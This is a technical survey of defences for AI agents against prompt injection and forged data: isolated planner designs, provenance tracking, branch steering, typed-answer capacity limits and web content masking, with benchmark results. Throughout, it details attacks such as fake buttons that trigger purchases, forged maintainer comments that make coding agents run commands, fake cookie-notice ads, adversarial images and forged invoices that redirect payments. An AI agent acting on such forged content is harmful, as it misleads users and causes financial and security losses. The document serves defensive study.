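Of the eight defences tested, four changed the text of the prompt: sandwiching, delimiters, paraphrasing and an added defensive instruction. The other four (Tool Filter, Task Shield, MELON and Progent) checked or restricted the agent's tool calls.

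Progent and MELON stopped almost all attacks that ordered a different action or abused delegated authority. None of the defences worked well against false totals, conditions or calculations, and even Progent and MELON did little better against these than an agent with no defence. They check whether a call is permitted, and sending money to the colleague is permitted even when a false total has made the amount wrong.

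Progent also completed less than 30% of the tasks when there was no attack. It took about 79% as long as the unprotected agent, which Wang, Li and colleagues attribute to early refusals rather than efficiency. Task Shield, which calls additional language models, took about three times as long as the unprotected agent.

None of the eight was a split agent, so AgentPI provides little direct evidence about isolation. A fixed plan would presumably stop the switch to a bill payment, as Progent did. But it would still pass the false dinner total to the transfer, because the user's request requires a total and the plan takes it from the transaction record.

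Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of prompt injection, in which data masquerades as an instruction, is too narrow. In a poisoned transfer, untrusted data becomes a trusted argument without acting as an instruction. One remedy they propose for future work would let untrusted data fill arguments but not influence branches. For the Novak request, this would let in the forged account number and forbid the 500-euro test that limits the loss. Their other suggestion, to check the integrity of data when it becomes an argument, fits the problem better.

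### When the source itself is forged

Sorting values by source works only if the agent identifies the source correctly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) attack that step in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. When an agent fetches an email, the mail service supplies some fields, such as the sender's address, and the sender writes others, such as the body. Ordinary software tracks exactly where each field ends, but a language model receives them as one stretch of text and has to infer the boundaries. An attacker can therefore write a body that the model misreads as containing a second email from someone else. The imitation does not have to be exact, because the model does not apply a parser's strict rules.

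Unlike ordinary prompt injection, the attack forges information about where something came from. The agent still does the user's task, but using this false information. Choi and colleagues demonstrated three versions on commercial and open-source agents.

- **Identifiers of buttons on a web page.** They asked agents to summarise product reviews. One review imitated a "read more" button that carried the identifier of the real "buy now" button, so the agent bought the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
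- **Names of authors.** A user asked a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended. The agent took a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and ran the stranger's command. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.
- **The record of earlier tool calls.** The description of a proposed code change imitated the result of a review that had never taken place. The same three coding agents merged the change without reading the real code.

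ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to email, also attributed messages to the wrong sender. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, resisted the button attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot easily predict. Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to the developers before publishing, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them.

Several of these agents asked the user for permission first, but this did not help much. Claude in Chrome asked whether it could click on the site but did not say which button it would click. Claude Code described the malicious package as the maintainer's suggestion, so the user had to judge the request using the forged information.

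Choi and colleagues also measured the weakness in six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all from the second half of 2025, on 157 test cases. The models returned forged values in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on structured records such as emails, and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on web page elements. Random labels on the fields reduced the rate for structured records to 3% or less. For web elements, they reduced the rate to zero unless the attacker guessed the label, in which case it was 60% to 100%.

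To test complete agents, they added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on GPT-5.2. An attack could succeed by changing a tool call or by putting false information in the agent's final answer.

| Defence | Success of forged-data attacks |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, an input filter | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck, a model that reviews actions | 45.4% |
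| IsolateGPT, a separate planner and executors | 40.7% |
| Random labels on fields | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| Progent, with rules on tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

Ordinary injected instructions succeeded in only 0.2% of 935 attempts on the same agent with no added defence. A developer who tested only those attacks would have thought the agent almost immune. Prompt Guard recognised none of the 108 forged-data attacks. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 for human review, but gave the right reason for only one.

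### Whether isolation helps with a false sender

CaMeL without policies, which only separates the planner from the quarantined model, roughly halved the attack success rate. The planner never read the forged records, but the quarantined model did, and it extracted the wrong values, which the plan then used. Isolation protects the choice of steps here, but it doesn't help the quarantined model identify the real sender.

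CaMeL's normal policies should have caught more of these values. Choi and colleagues traced the failure to a bug that dropped the provenance labels when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's output. They reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. Strict mode, which also tracks implicit flows, stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the unprotected agent.

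A planner can avoid part of the problem by not using a model to get facts that ordinary code can look up. If the plan needs the sender of an email, the interpreter can read the sender field, and text in the body can't change it. The invoice program does this at A, where the mail tool selects the message. If the planner had given the quarantined model ten emails and asked for the latest one from Novak, text in any of them could have imitated a Novak invoice.

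Reading the field directly does not help if the field is misleading, as with a false display name. It also does not help when the agent needs a fact that appears only in free text, such as the name of the technician who did the repair.

The same weakness causes errors even without an attacker. In one of Stanley and colleagues' tests, a plan asked the quarantined model to find the latest email about resetting a password for a service called TechServices. The model picked an email from an unsafe sender, and the plan used that address without further checks. In another case, with a variant of their system, the model had to add up prices from a website that returned an error page, and it answered $0. If the quarantined model also answered 0 for an unreadable Novak invoice, the amount would pass the check that it is under 500 euros.

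### What authentication outside the model adds

Mail servers can authenticate senders, and cryptographic signatures can show that nobody has altered a document since a known party signed it. These checks do not rely on a language model, so the text of an email cannot change their results. The results also have to be in a form that email text cannot imitate. For example, the mail tool can return a separate true-or-false value, which the interpreter can test before paying. If the tool instead adds the words "sender verified" to the text that a model reads, an attacker can write the same words.

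For the Novak request, the interpreter could require a verified sender whose address matches the one in the user's records. That would still leave the invoice's contents unchecked.

Payment systems face the same limitation. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examines Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses cryptographic signatures to ensure that the system executes the transaction the user approved. But the model that interprets the user's wishes also writes the payment mandate, partly from content it finds while shopping. In one attack, instructions hidden in a product description influenced how the agent ranked products, so the signature would protect a purchase that the seller helped choose.

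A signature helps more when it covers values from a trusted source. If the user signs a payment to Novak's saved account before the agent opens the email, the bank can reject any other account. But the bank will receive a valid authorisation to pay the forger if the user signs whatever account the agent found in the forged invoice.

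## Conditions that choose between approved branches

The amount on Novak's invoice determines whether the agent pays and, if it does, how much. Foerster and colleagues call it branch steering when an attacker supplies data that makes an approved plan take the branch the attacker prefers. The attacker adds no step to the plan and needs no hidden instruction.

### Steering the invoice program

Anyone who can set the amount can steer the test at point C. Suppose Novak has done 900 euros' worth of work and doesn't want to wait for the user to review the bill. It can send an invoice for 450 euros this week and another for 450 the next, and an agent given the same request both times will pay both. Someone can also prevent a payment by writing under Novak's name and asking for 620 euros. The program opens only the latest email, so the agent skips the payment and Novak's real bill goes overdue.

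The test does limit the attacker, because the program pays the same amount that it tests. To reach the payment branch, an attacker has to keep the amount below 500 euros. If the planner had replaced the comparison with a question to the quarantined model, such as "is this a routine bill?", a yes would trigger the payment without limiting the amount. Plans for agents that operate a computer through its screen contain many questions like this.

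Steering preserves control-flow integrity as Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, but breaks data-flow integrity. The email influences the decision to pay by affecting which step runs, not through a copied value, so a provenance label on the amount does not automatically cover that decision. Security researchers call this kind of influence an implicit flow.

### Why plans for screens have so many branches

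An ordinary computer-use agent takes a screenshot after every action and decides what to do next. A planner kept away from untrusted content cannot do this, since almost anything on a screen may come from an outsider. It has only the user's request, which is often a single sentence. In one example from Foerster and colleagues, the user asks for this month's weather forecast for Manchester. The request doesn't indicate whether a browser is open, whether it is already on a weather site, or whether a cookie notice covers the page. The planner has to write down in advance what the agent should do in each case, and the number of combinations multiplies with each further step.

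Foerster and colleagues noticed that their early plans failed mostly because they assumed too much about the state of the computer. They therefore instructed the planner to follow a pattern called observe, verify, act. Here is a simplified fragment of a plan for the request "Browse the natural products database", which starts on the website drugs.com:

```python
summary = describe_screen("Is a browser open, and on what page?")  # observe

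on_site = check(summary, "We are viewing a website.")              # verify

if on_site == "OK":                                                # act
    search_this_site("natural products database")
else:
    search_the_web("natural products database")
```

A quarantined model that can process images writes the summary. The `check` function then sends the summary and the planner's hypothesis to a language model and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. Ordinary code runs the branch that matches the result. Anyone who controls that result can therefore choose which branch runs, even though the planner wrote both.

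The "verify" step compares the hypothesis only with the summary, not with the screen, so a false summary can pass even when the comparison is accurate.

Foerster and colleagues measured how much branching this produces by parsing the plans and counting every "if" statement as a branch. They compared 886 plans written with their full instructions, 886 written without the optimised instructions, and 242 plans for AgentDojo.

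| Average per plan | Screen tasks, full instructions | Screen tasks, unoptimised | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 213.3 | 71.6 | 51.8 |
| Tool calls | 41.1 | 19.8 | 4.9 |
| Branches | 39.7 | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model | 24.2 | 7.9 | 1.9 |

An attacker who can mislead the quarantined model could therefore target about 24 conditions in a typical screen plan, compared with about two in an AgentDojo plan. Plans for the Chrome browser, where outsiders write most of the content the agent encounters, had almost 34. The full instructions made the plans more useful but also tripled the number of conditions that depend on a quarantined model.

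A plan with 24 independent yes-or-no conditions would have $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, possible paths. Nesting conditions reduces that number and repeating them in a loop increases it, but a user still can't review every path before approving the plan.

Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES to let its step-by-step planner see the true-or-false results of checks. A planner that could run unlimited checks could eventually reconstruct everything on the screen, so they capped each run at 15 screen actions and 70 calls in total, and let the planner reuse any one variable at most five times.

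### How often the plans succeed

OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications, of which 339 have an automatic test of success. Foerster and colleagues used GPT-5 as the planner and tried three models in the quarantined role. For most comparisons, they used only tasks that the same model had already solved alone, without isolation.

| Quarantined model | Tasks | Solved in 1 attempt | Within 3 attempts | Within 5 attempts |
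|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 it had solved alone | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 it had solved alone | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 it had solved alone | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | All 339 with a test | 15.0% | 22.7% | Not tested |

The last three columns are pass@k scores, which count a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Foerster and colleagues describe pass@k as an upper bound, because it assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt. Relying on repeated attempts is a problem for an agent that acts in the world, because five attempts at a bank transfer could send the money more than once, and every new attempt gives an attacker another chance.

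The caveat matters for their two headline results. They report that isolation improved the small UI-TARS model by up to 19%, from 24.4% to 29.0% of all OSWorld tasks, but the lower figure allows one attempt per task and the higher figure allows three. Both figures include the 30 tasks without a test, which OSWorld counts as solved. With one attempt per task, the isolated agent solved 51 of the 339 testable tasks, fewer than the 60 that UI-TARS solved alone.

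The other headline figure, that large models retain up to 57% of their performance, is Claude's score within five attempts. On the first attempt it retained 28.4%. Claude's baseline was also low, at about 37%, because Foerster and colleagues stopped every run after 15 steps to save time and money. Its published score with 50 steps was 58.1%. On the other hand, they tested only tasks that Claude had solved alone, which leaves out any that the isolated agent might have solved and Claude had not.

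The number of tasks solved depended heavily on the planner. In a trial of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 within five attempts, and three others solved six each. The weaker planners' plans covered fewer situations, and some planners produced nearly the same plan every time, so further attempts helped them little.

### Two attacks through advertisements

Foerster and colleagues tested branch steering with an attacker who controls only an advertisement on a page the agent visits. Both attacks target the function that takes a description of an on-screen item and returns its position for the next click.

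In one attack, an advertisement looks like a cookie notice. Browsing plans have to handle cookie notices before anything else, so an attacker can predict that the agent will look for one. The quarantined model returns the advertisement's position, the agent clicks it, and the browser opens the attacker's site. The attack succeeded when there was no further check. Foerster and colleagues expect the same weakness in other routines that nearly every plan contains, such as checking for a login page or closing a welcome screen.

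The attack can also span several pages. Each search for a cookie notice covers whatever is on the screen at that moment, and the call to the quarantined model doesn't specify which page should be open at that step of the plan. An attacker can therefore place a false notice on a page that the agent reaches late in the task.

The other attack altered the pixels of an advertisement on drugs.com. The altered advertisement would look like random noise to a person. When asked to find the link to the natural products database, UI-TARS instead returned the position of a link to a particular drug, and its output described the drug as a natural product. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a drug company could use this attack to draw agents to its product page. They computed the image for that one model and page, so the result shows that such an image can exist but provides little evidence of how often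 the attack would work elsewhere.

### Checking the answer against the page or another model

Foerster and colleagues tried to catch false answers with redundancy, an old technique from fault-tolerant computing in which a system does the same job in more than one way and treats disagreement as a fault. If a check finds a likely attack, the agent stops and gives the user a record of the run.

One check gives a separate model the proposed click and the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured description of a page. The model looks for signs that the click would land on an advertisement. This works for a simple banner because the site puts it in a frame labelled "Advertisement". But some advertisers may supply their own page code along with the picture. An attacker who does this writes the part of the DOM that the check depends on, and can leave out the label.

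The stronger check also requires models to agree. GPT-5 looks at the screenshot and the quarantined model's answer, while Claude Haiku 4.5 looks at the DOM. This is meant to catch images whose pixels were altered to fool one model, since those should seldom fool a different one. However, a convincing imitation of a cookie notice can deceive any model that sees it, and people too.

| | Comparison with the DOM | Agreement between models |
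|---|---|---|
| Cookie attacks flagged | 6 of 10 (simple banners) | 5 of 10 (banners with their own code) |
| False alarms, Chrome tasks | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| False alarms, other tasks | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Cost of running 17 tasks | $11.57 | $18.37 |

The samples are small, but neither check comes near a guarantee. Without the checks, the same 17 tasks cost $5.40. All the false alarms on Chrome tasks came from genuine cookie notices, and the only other false alarm came from a spreadsheet cell. The checkers had also received instructions written specifically for attacks in banner ads. When Foerster and colleagues tried to cover a wider range of attacks, the agent became much less useful.

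The altered image got past both checks, even when they were set to tolerate a very high rate of false alarms. The page looked ordinary, and the attack had made UI-TARS produce a plausible explanation along with the wrong position, so the answer seemed to fit the request.

Some cookie attacks failed because of how the planner worded its search. When the plan searched for a button in the page's structure, a simple banner ad could not match, because the advertiser could supply only a picture and a link. Narrower searches might therefore stop some attacks that the checks miss.

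Foerster and colleagues ran all of these experiments without data policies and describe their setup as a worst case. They left the policies out because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. Without policies, the results look worse than a well-configured agent's would, but no ready-made set of policies existed for screens.

### When steering is less serious than an injected instruction

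Foerster and colleagues say that attacks on data flow typically only make the agent less useful. This is true of many plans. If the branches lead to two weather sites, an attacker who chooses between them gains very little.

To state the condition more exactly, let $B$ be the set of branches an attacker can select, $b^*$ the branch that the true facts would select, and $L(b)$ the user's loss if branch $b$ runs with the worst arguments the attacker can supply. The most that steering can cost the user is

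$$\max_{b \in B} L(b) - L(b^*).$$

An attacker chooses branches deliberately, so a plan is as dangerous as its most harmful branch. If 39 branches are harmless and one empties an account, the attacker can steer the agent to that one. Steering can't do more harm than an injected instruction could do through an unprotected agent with the same tools, because every branch is limited to those tools. But it can do as much harm if the plan includes the worst action the tools allow.

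Whether a branch is harmless also depends on the steps that follow it. Clicking a false cookie notice does little damage alone, but if the next planned step enters a password, the agent may enter it on the attacker's site unless the plan checks the address first. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, because skipping a payment, a cancellation or an order for medicine can cause a loss that nobody notices until the deadline has passed.

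Foerster and colleagues list what an attacker would need for different goals. To send the agent to a malicious site or into a dead end, the attacker needs to give one false answer to a search that almost every plan contains. A fraudulent transfer is harder, because the user's own task must already include a transfer. The attacker also has to falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button, while the agent is logged in. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something and later sends something, and the attacker has to control both steps.

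Most of these obstacles are absent in the Novak case. The user has asked for a payment, so the plan contains one. The account number and the amount come from one answer about one email, and the amount also determines the result of the test. The attacker doesn't have to guess when the agent is logged in, since the payment tool is available whenever the user makes the request. An attacker can therefore cause a transfer much more easily with a false invoice than with a false button. Zingrillo and colleagues later built STEER-Bench, a set of tasks that includes bank transfers and changes to clinical doses, and found that 89.5% of its attacks succeeded against this plain two-model design.

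A branch can also reveal information about the user. A supplier who sends bills of different sizes and sees which ones get paid can work out the 500-euro limit. Dongol describes a less obvious case, in which an injected message goes out only if the private value it contains equals a reply the user has approved. The attacker receives the same reply whether or not the two match, but it arrives one step earlier if they do, so anyone who can time it can detect the match.

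### Fallbacks that widen the plan

The natural products plan has many more branches than the fragment above. GPT-5 wrote it, and Foerster and colleagues present it as a good plan because it covers so many situations. After searching drugs.com, the agent checks whether the page shows relevant results. If the answer is anything other than OK, the agent leaves the site and searches the web. It looks for three named scientific databases among the results, and if it finds none, it accepts any link that clearly leads to a natural products database.

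The user was on drugs.com and wanted something on that site. The fallback lets the agent finish on any website whose own description fits the task, including one set up by an attacker. The attacker can get the agent off drugs.com without producing a false answer, by making the page confusing enough to return UNKNOWN, which has the same effect as FAIL. The plan's last test doesn't prevent this, because both of its branches mark the task as finished.

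A helpful planner could weaken the invoice program in the same way. Suppose it pays Novak's saved account but also provides for a change of bank:

```python
account = get_saved_payee("Novak Plumbing").account

changed = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Does the email say that the supplier has changed banks?",
    email,
    answer_form=yes_or_no
)

if changed:
    account = invoice.account                # the fallback

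if invoice.amount < 500:
    pay(account=account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

Without the fallback, all 50,000 of the program's possible payment outcomes pay either Novak or nobody. The fallback lets a forger direct payments to any account again by writing that Novak has changed banks, so the saved account protects the user only when a forgery doesn't mention such a change.

More generally, let $p$ be a plan and $f$ be everything the agent could do after entering a new fallback. If an attacker can trigger the fallback, the reachable outcomes grow from $R(p)$ to $R(p) \cup R(f)$. A fallback that stops and tells the user about the new account makes no new payments possible. But it leaves the task unfinished, and benchmarks such as OSWorld give no credit for sensibly refusing to continue a solvable task.

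Designers therefore have a reason to keep adding branches. Zingrillo and colleagues generate five plans for the same request and merge them into one program that keeps their differences as separate branches. Of 55 tasks that had taken two to five attempts with ordinary plans, the merged plans completed 27 on the first attempt. But an attacker then needs only one carelessly written fallback from any of the five plans, unless each branch has its own limits, as in their system COBRA.

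## Short typed answers: how much they carry and what they can choose

If a planner can get a few facts during a task, its plan needs fewer branches than one written entirely in advance, and the planner can handle tasks that nobody could script. Typed answers, such as a yes or no, a number, or an item from a fixed list, provide those facts without giving the planner an instruction.

Short typed answers block injected instructions because they leave no room for the words an instruction needs. If the question is whether an email is an invoice, the planner can receive only "yes" or "no", whatever the email contains. An outsider who wrote the email can't write the planner's next step, but can still influence which step it takes.

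### Counting the bits in an answer

The capacity of an answer is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of values it can take. *NIFuzz* (2025) uses this calculation to measure how much secret data a program reveals. If a program's secret input can produce four different outputs, each run reveals at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The same calculation works for untrusted data coming in. If the quarantined model must choose one of $k$ answers, the content it reads can pass at most $\log_2 k$ bits to the planner. With $n$ such answers there are $k^n$ possible sequences, so the limit becomes

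$$\log_2 k^n = n \log_2 k .$$

The limit holds even if the planner chooses each question after reading the previous answer.

*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents with partly machine-checked safety properties, includes a reader of this kind. In its example, an agent sorts bug reports. A small program gives a web page to a fresh model with no permissions, asks it whether the page reports a certain type of fault, and accepts "yes", "no" or "unclear". Three possible answers carry at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The program turns every other reply, failure or timeout into "unclear", since a visible crash would amount to a fourth answer. If the planner can tell a fast reply from a slow one, a hijacked model can pass on an extra bit by choosing whether to delay its answer.

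Numbers also need limits, because computers store letters as numbers and an integer with no maximum can therefore hold a text of any length. The codes for the letters of "pay" are 112, 97 and 121, and written one after another in binary they form the integer 7,364,985. A long list of small numbers can spell out a message in the same way. The planner would still have to decode the message and act on it, but a designer who wants a guarantee cannot assume that it won't. This is why Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists.

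*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev et al., 2026) sets tighter limits for an agent that browses the web. The planner must give a minimum and a maximum for every number it requests. A list of choices can have at most ten items, and the planner can ask at most five questions about any one page element. Five answers, each chosen from ten options, carry about 16.6 bits, or roughly two characters of ordinary text. But dates have no range, and the year-month-day format allows about 3.65 million of them, so five date answers can carry about 109 bits, or 13 characters. An attacker who posts 20 comments also gets up to five questions for each one.

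The limits also guard against a mistake by the planner. A planner that needs an unknown name could try to extract it one letter at a time, which would rebuild the free text that the design is meant to keep out. Nikolić and colleagues tell the planner not to do this, and if it tries anyway, the limit of five questions stops it after a few letters.

### Types ordered by capacity, and endorsement

Costa and colleagues build capacity into the labels that FIDES attaches to values. Each label already shows whether a value is trusted and whether it is confidential. They add the value's type, and order the types by how much information they can carry:

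$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum}[\text{"a"},\text{"b"},\text{"c"}] \sqsubseteq \text{string}.$$

A Boolean (a true-or-false value) carries one bit, a choice from three items carries 1.58 bits, and a string of text can carry any number of bits. The types are ordered, and when the software combines two values, the result gets the lowest type that covers both. For example, a Boolean combined with a string counts as a string.

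A policy can then treat an untrusted Boolean differently from an untrusted string. It might let the planner make a consequential call after reading the Boolean but not after reading the string. Allowing the call is a form of endorsement, which the designer justifies on the grounds that the outsider has contributed only one bit.

The ordering does not count answers. Combining two Booleans gives another Boolean label, although together they carry two bits. A planner that has read 100 yes-or-no answers therefore has the same type label as one that has read a single answer. Limiting the total requires a separate counter. Nikolić and colleagues, for example, allow five questions per element.

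A one-bit answer can also let through much more than one bit of untrusted data. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks an agent to read the three newest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any of them does, restricts the answer to a Boolean, and reads it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a hidden variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. The email's sender has passed only one bit to the planner, but that bit triggers a calendar call whose date, time and participants all come from the same email.

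Costa and colleagues did not test this kind of endorsement. They left constrained decoding out of the version of FIDES they ran on AgentDojo because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it. Their results show how well the rest of the label system works, but not whether a policy that accepts short answers is safe in practice.

*The LLMbda Calculus* makes endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted, an explicit command in the agent's program. In its example, an agent replies to incoming emails and puts a category in the subject line. The email tool accepts only trusted subjects, but the category comes from a quarantined model that has read a stranger's message. The program therefore maps the model's answer to one of $n$ fixed tags, then endorses the tag. The stranger can influence the choice of tag, and so control at most $\log_2 n$ bits, but cannot write their own subject.

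A reviewer can search for an explicit command. In FIDES, according to *The LLMbda Calculus*, nobody can tell from a given run whether a short value that got through was an intended exception or a leak. The calculus also keeps trust separate from secrecy, and has a machine-checked proof that endorsing a value cannot make secret data public. The proof does not cover whether the endorsed category is correct.

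### What one bit can release

Suppose a user has eight saved suppliers and asks an agent to pay whichever one sent today's invoice. The quarantined model chooses one of eight names, which takes three bits. Anyone who controls the invoice can therefore direct the payment to any of the eight, including a supplier with nothing due. A one-bit answer can do more damage if the agent is holding a large final payment and the answer is whether a builder has reported that the work is finished.

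| Question to the quarantined model | Most it can carry | What a false answer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which of eight saved suppliers sent this invoice? | 3 bits | Pay the wrong supplier |
| Has the builder finished the work? | 1 bit | Release 40,000 euros too early |
| How many minutes did the visit last, from 0 to 1,000? | About 10 bits | Put a wrong number in the user's log |

Capacity measures how many outcomes an outsider can choose between, but the harm depends on what those outcomes are. Reducing the number of possible answers helps only if it removes a harmful one. *L3M* points out that an answer of "no" can still be wrong. The builder question already has only two possible answers, and the user needs both, including the dangerous one.

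In some plans, an answer that carries more bits is safer. The invoice program receives Novak's amount as a number, so an attacker controls about 15.6 bits but can't get a payment of 500 euros or more. If the program instead received only a yes or no on whether the amount is under 500 euros, and the payment tool took the amount from the email, a false one-bit answer would allow a payment of any size.

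Answers that are harmless separately can also do harm together. Even if a designer has approved the list of suppliers and the range of amounts, an agent might take the supplier from one email and the amount from another, and pay the electrician's 480 euros to the window cleaner. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, lists this as a limit of isolation, which does not guarantee that typed or endorsed values will be appropriate when they are later combined.

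### Shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs with typed answers

Jacob and colleagues built three agents that have to reason about untrusted content. Each has an ordinary version and a version restricted to typed answers and hidden variables.

The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million real products. WebShop has no customer reviews, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 for support and for relevance. The planner receives the median of each score and the number of reviews, along with the rest of the product page. In the attack, one review of the product the user wants ends with a warning that the product is a banned substance and an order to go back and buy something else.

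The scheduling agent negotiates a meeting by email. Jacob and colleagues generated calendars for 200 imaginary people and paired them for 100 negotiations. The quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of one-hour slots between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on any day of the week. There are 63 possible slots, so each item on the list carries just under six bits. The meeting's description stays in a hidden variable, and a separate model that never reads the emails writes the replies. The attacker asks for the user's whole calendar, including private event descriptions, but with typed answers that request never reaches the planner. The other person can still find out which hours are free by suggesting them one by one, as anyone arranging a meeting could.

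For the bug-fixing agent, Jacob and colleagues used 180 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark made from real bug reports. Typed answers are a tight fit here, because bug reports explain things in prose. The restricted agent does the work in four steps:

1. A quarantined agent reads the report and explores a copy of the code. It returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three levels of difficulty, and a short list of suspicious regions of code. Each region consists of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug".
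2. A planning agent, which has not read the report, examines a clean copy of the code and writes three possible plans in ordinary language.
3. A judge that has read the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent carries out that plan on another clean copy.

These answers carry more information than the shopping scores. In a project with 4,096 files of 1,000 lines each, one region can carry about 34 bits if the software rejects lines that don't exist. Five regions, the category and the difficulty together carry about 177 bits. The judge adds at most 1.58 bits by choosing among three plans, but an attacker who controls the judge cannot change the plans' contents.

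Jacob and colleagues attacked this agent by adding a request to create an unrelated file at the end of the bug report. They measured usefulness separately, without an attack.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, typed answers | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, typed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
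| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restricted shopping and scheduling agents did as well as the ordinary ones. This is unsurprising for scheduling, since a time slot is most of what the agent needs to know. The shopping result is weaker evidence, because both versions failed nearly four times out of five. In bug fixing, the agent using typed answers succeeded about a third less often than the ordinary one. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the report's natural language, and they also needed considerable testing to find a set of fields that worked. Someone would have to repeat that testing for each new kind of task.

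The zeros in the last column follow from the design, and the experiments confirm that the software behaved as intended. The zeros apply only to the goals of the attacks, which were to make the agent leave a product page, reveal a calendar or create a file. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still mislead the quarantined agent into returning irrelevant information. They exclude this from their threat model and describe the result as harm to the agent's usefulness.

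That description understates the risk in some uses of these agents. A false bug report could name correct login code as the suspected fault, and the agent might then change it. Even if a planner receives only typed answers, its actions still need a check, such as a person reviewing the code before anyone uses it.

### Masking the untrusted parts of a web page

Jacob and colleagues chose the fields for each agent in advance, whereas Untrusted Content Masking, a method from Nikolić and colleagues, lets the planner write its own questions while it works. The method is meant for web pages, where a site's own menus and buttons appear next to reviews, comments and advertisements from third parties.

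Before the planner gets a screenshot, software replaces each untrusted element with a placeholder such as "merchant-name:3". The planner can still use the menus and the layout, and it can click a placeholder if the hidden element is a link or button. To find out what an element contains, the planner sends the quarantined model the element's name, a question and the required answer type. The permitted types are Boolean, integer, floating-point number, date and a choice from a list. The quarantined model writes down its reasoning first, but the software passes on only the answer, and only if it fits the required type.

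This avoids the long plans that Foerster and colleagues needed for screens. The planner can look at the trusted parts of a page after each click and decide what to do next, so it doesn't have to prepare for every cookie notice in advance.

In the main experiments, the site's owner marks which elements are untrusted. Nikolić and colleagues labelled three sites by hand and found that 15 to 30 rules were enough for each. They assume that the owner is honest, and they count content as untrusted only if the owner cannot vouch for it. An invoice on Novak's own website would therefore be trusted, even if Novak had inflated the bill.

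For sites without labels, a model wrote the rules from the page's structure, with all text removed so that nobody could inject instructions into the labelling. Compared with the hand-made labels, the model missed no types of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The planner can still see any element the model misses.

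Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on ten websites they had built, including a bank, a shop and a forum, with ten tasks on each. Half of the tasks needed information from untrusted content. The three planners, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking multiplied the median cost per task by 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the planner and the kind of task. About 15% of the tasks cost less with masking, apparently because the planner had less clutter to look through.

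The tests on a working copy of GitLab used 41 kinds of task from the WebArena benchmark. The planners marked four of these as unsolvable with typed answers, because each needed free text such as a contributor's name or email address. When a user could approve text answers, the masked agents completed as many tasks as the unprotected ones.

Nikolić and colleagues tested security with 12 attacks from WASP, a benchmark that plants injected instructions on GitLab pages. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers gave the planted issues more believable titles and, for three of the attacks, had a model rewrite the text for up to five rounds until the attack succeeded. They also changed the user's task so that the agent could not ignore the planted text. The agent had to read an issue and post one comment if the issue mentioned critical data loss and a different comment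 if it did not.

| Defence, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% ± 8 | 97% ± 5 |
| A defensive prompt supplied with WASP | 8% ± 8 | 100% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 0% | 100% |
| Masking with the issue text wrongly marked as trusted | 6% ± 5 | Not reported |

With 12 attacks, a rate of 17% means that about two succeeded. This is a small sample, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it, because masking's zero follows from the planner never receiving the text. The last row is more useful to someone who wants to deploy the method, since it shows that one wrong label brought the attack success rate back to about the level of the defensive prompt.

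The attackers' goals in WASP are actions such as deleting a project or creating an access token. Nikolić and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if it only made the agent post the wrong comment. But a single Boolean decides which of the two comments the agent posts, so whoever writes the issue can make it post the wrong one with one false sentence about data loss.

### How an attacker gets an item chosen

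A false answer matters more when the agent uses it to choose something. Nikolić and colleagues use the term selection hijacking for attacks that corrupt the answers so that an agent choosing among several untrusted candidates picks the wrong one. To look for such attacks on GitLab, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to work out what an attacker could achieve by setting each of the quarantined model's answers to any value of its declared type. Most of the results only made the agent less useful, for example by falsely indicating that an action had failed, but two affected security.

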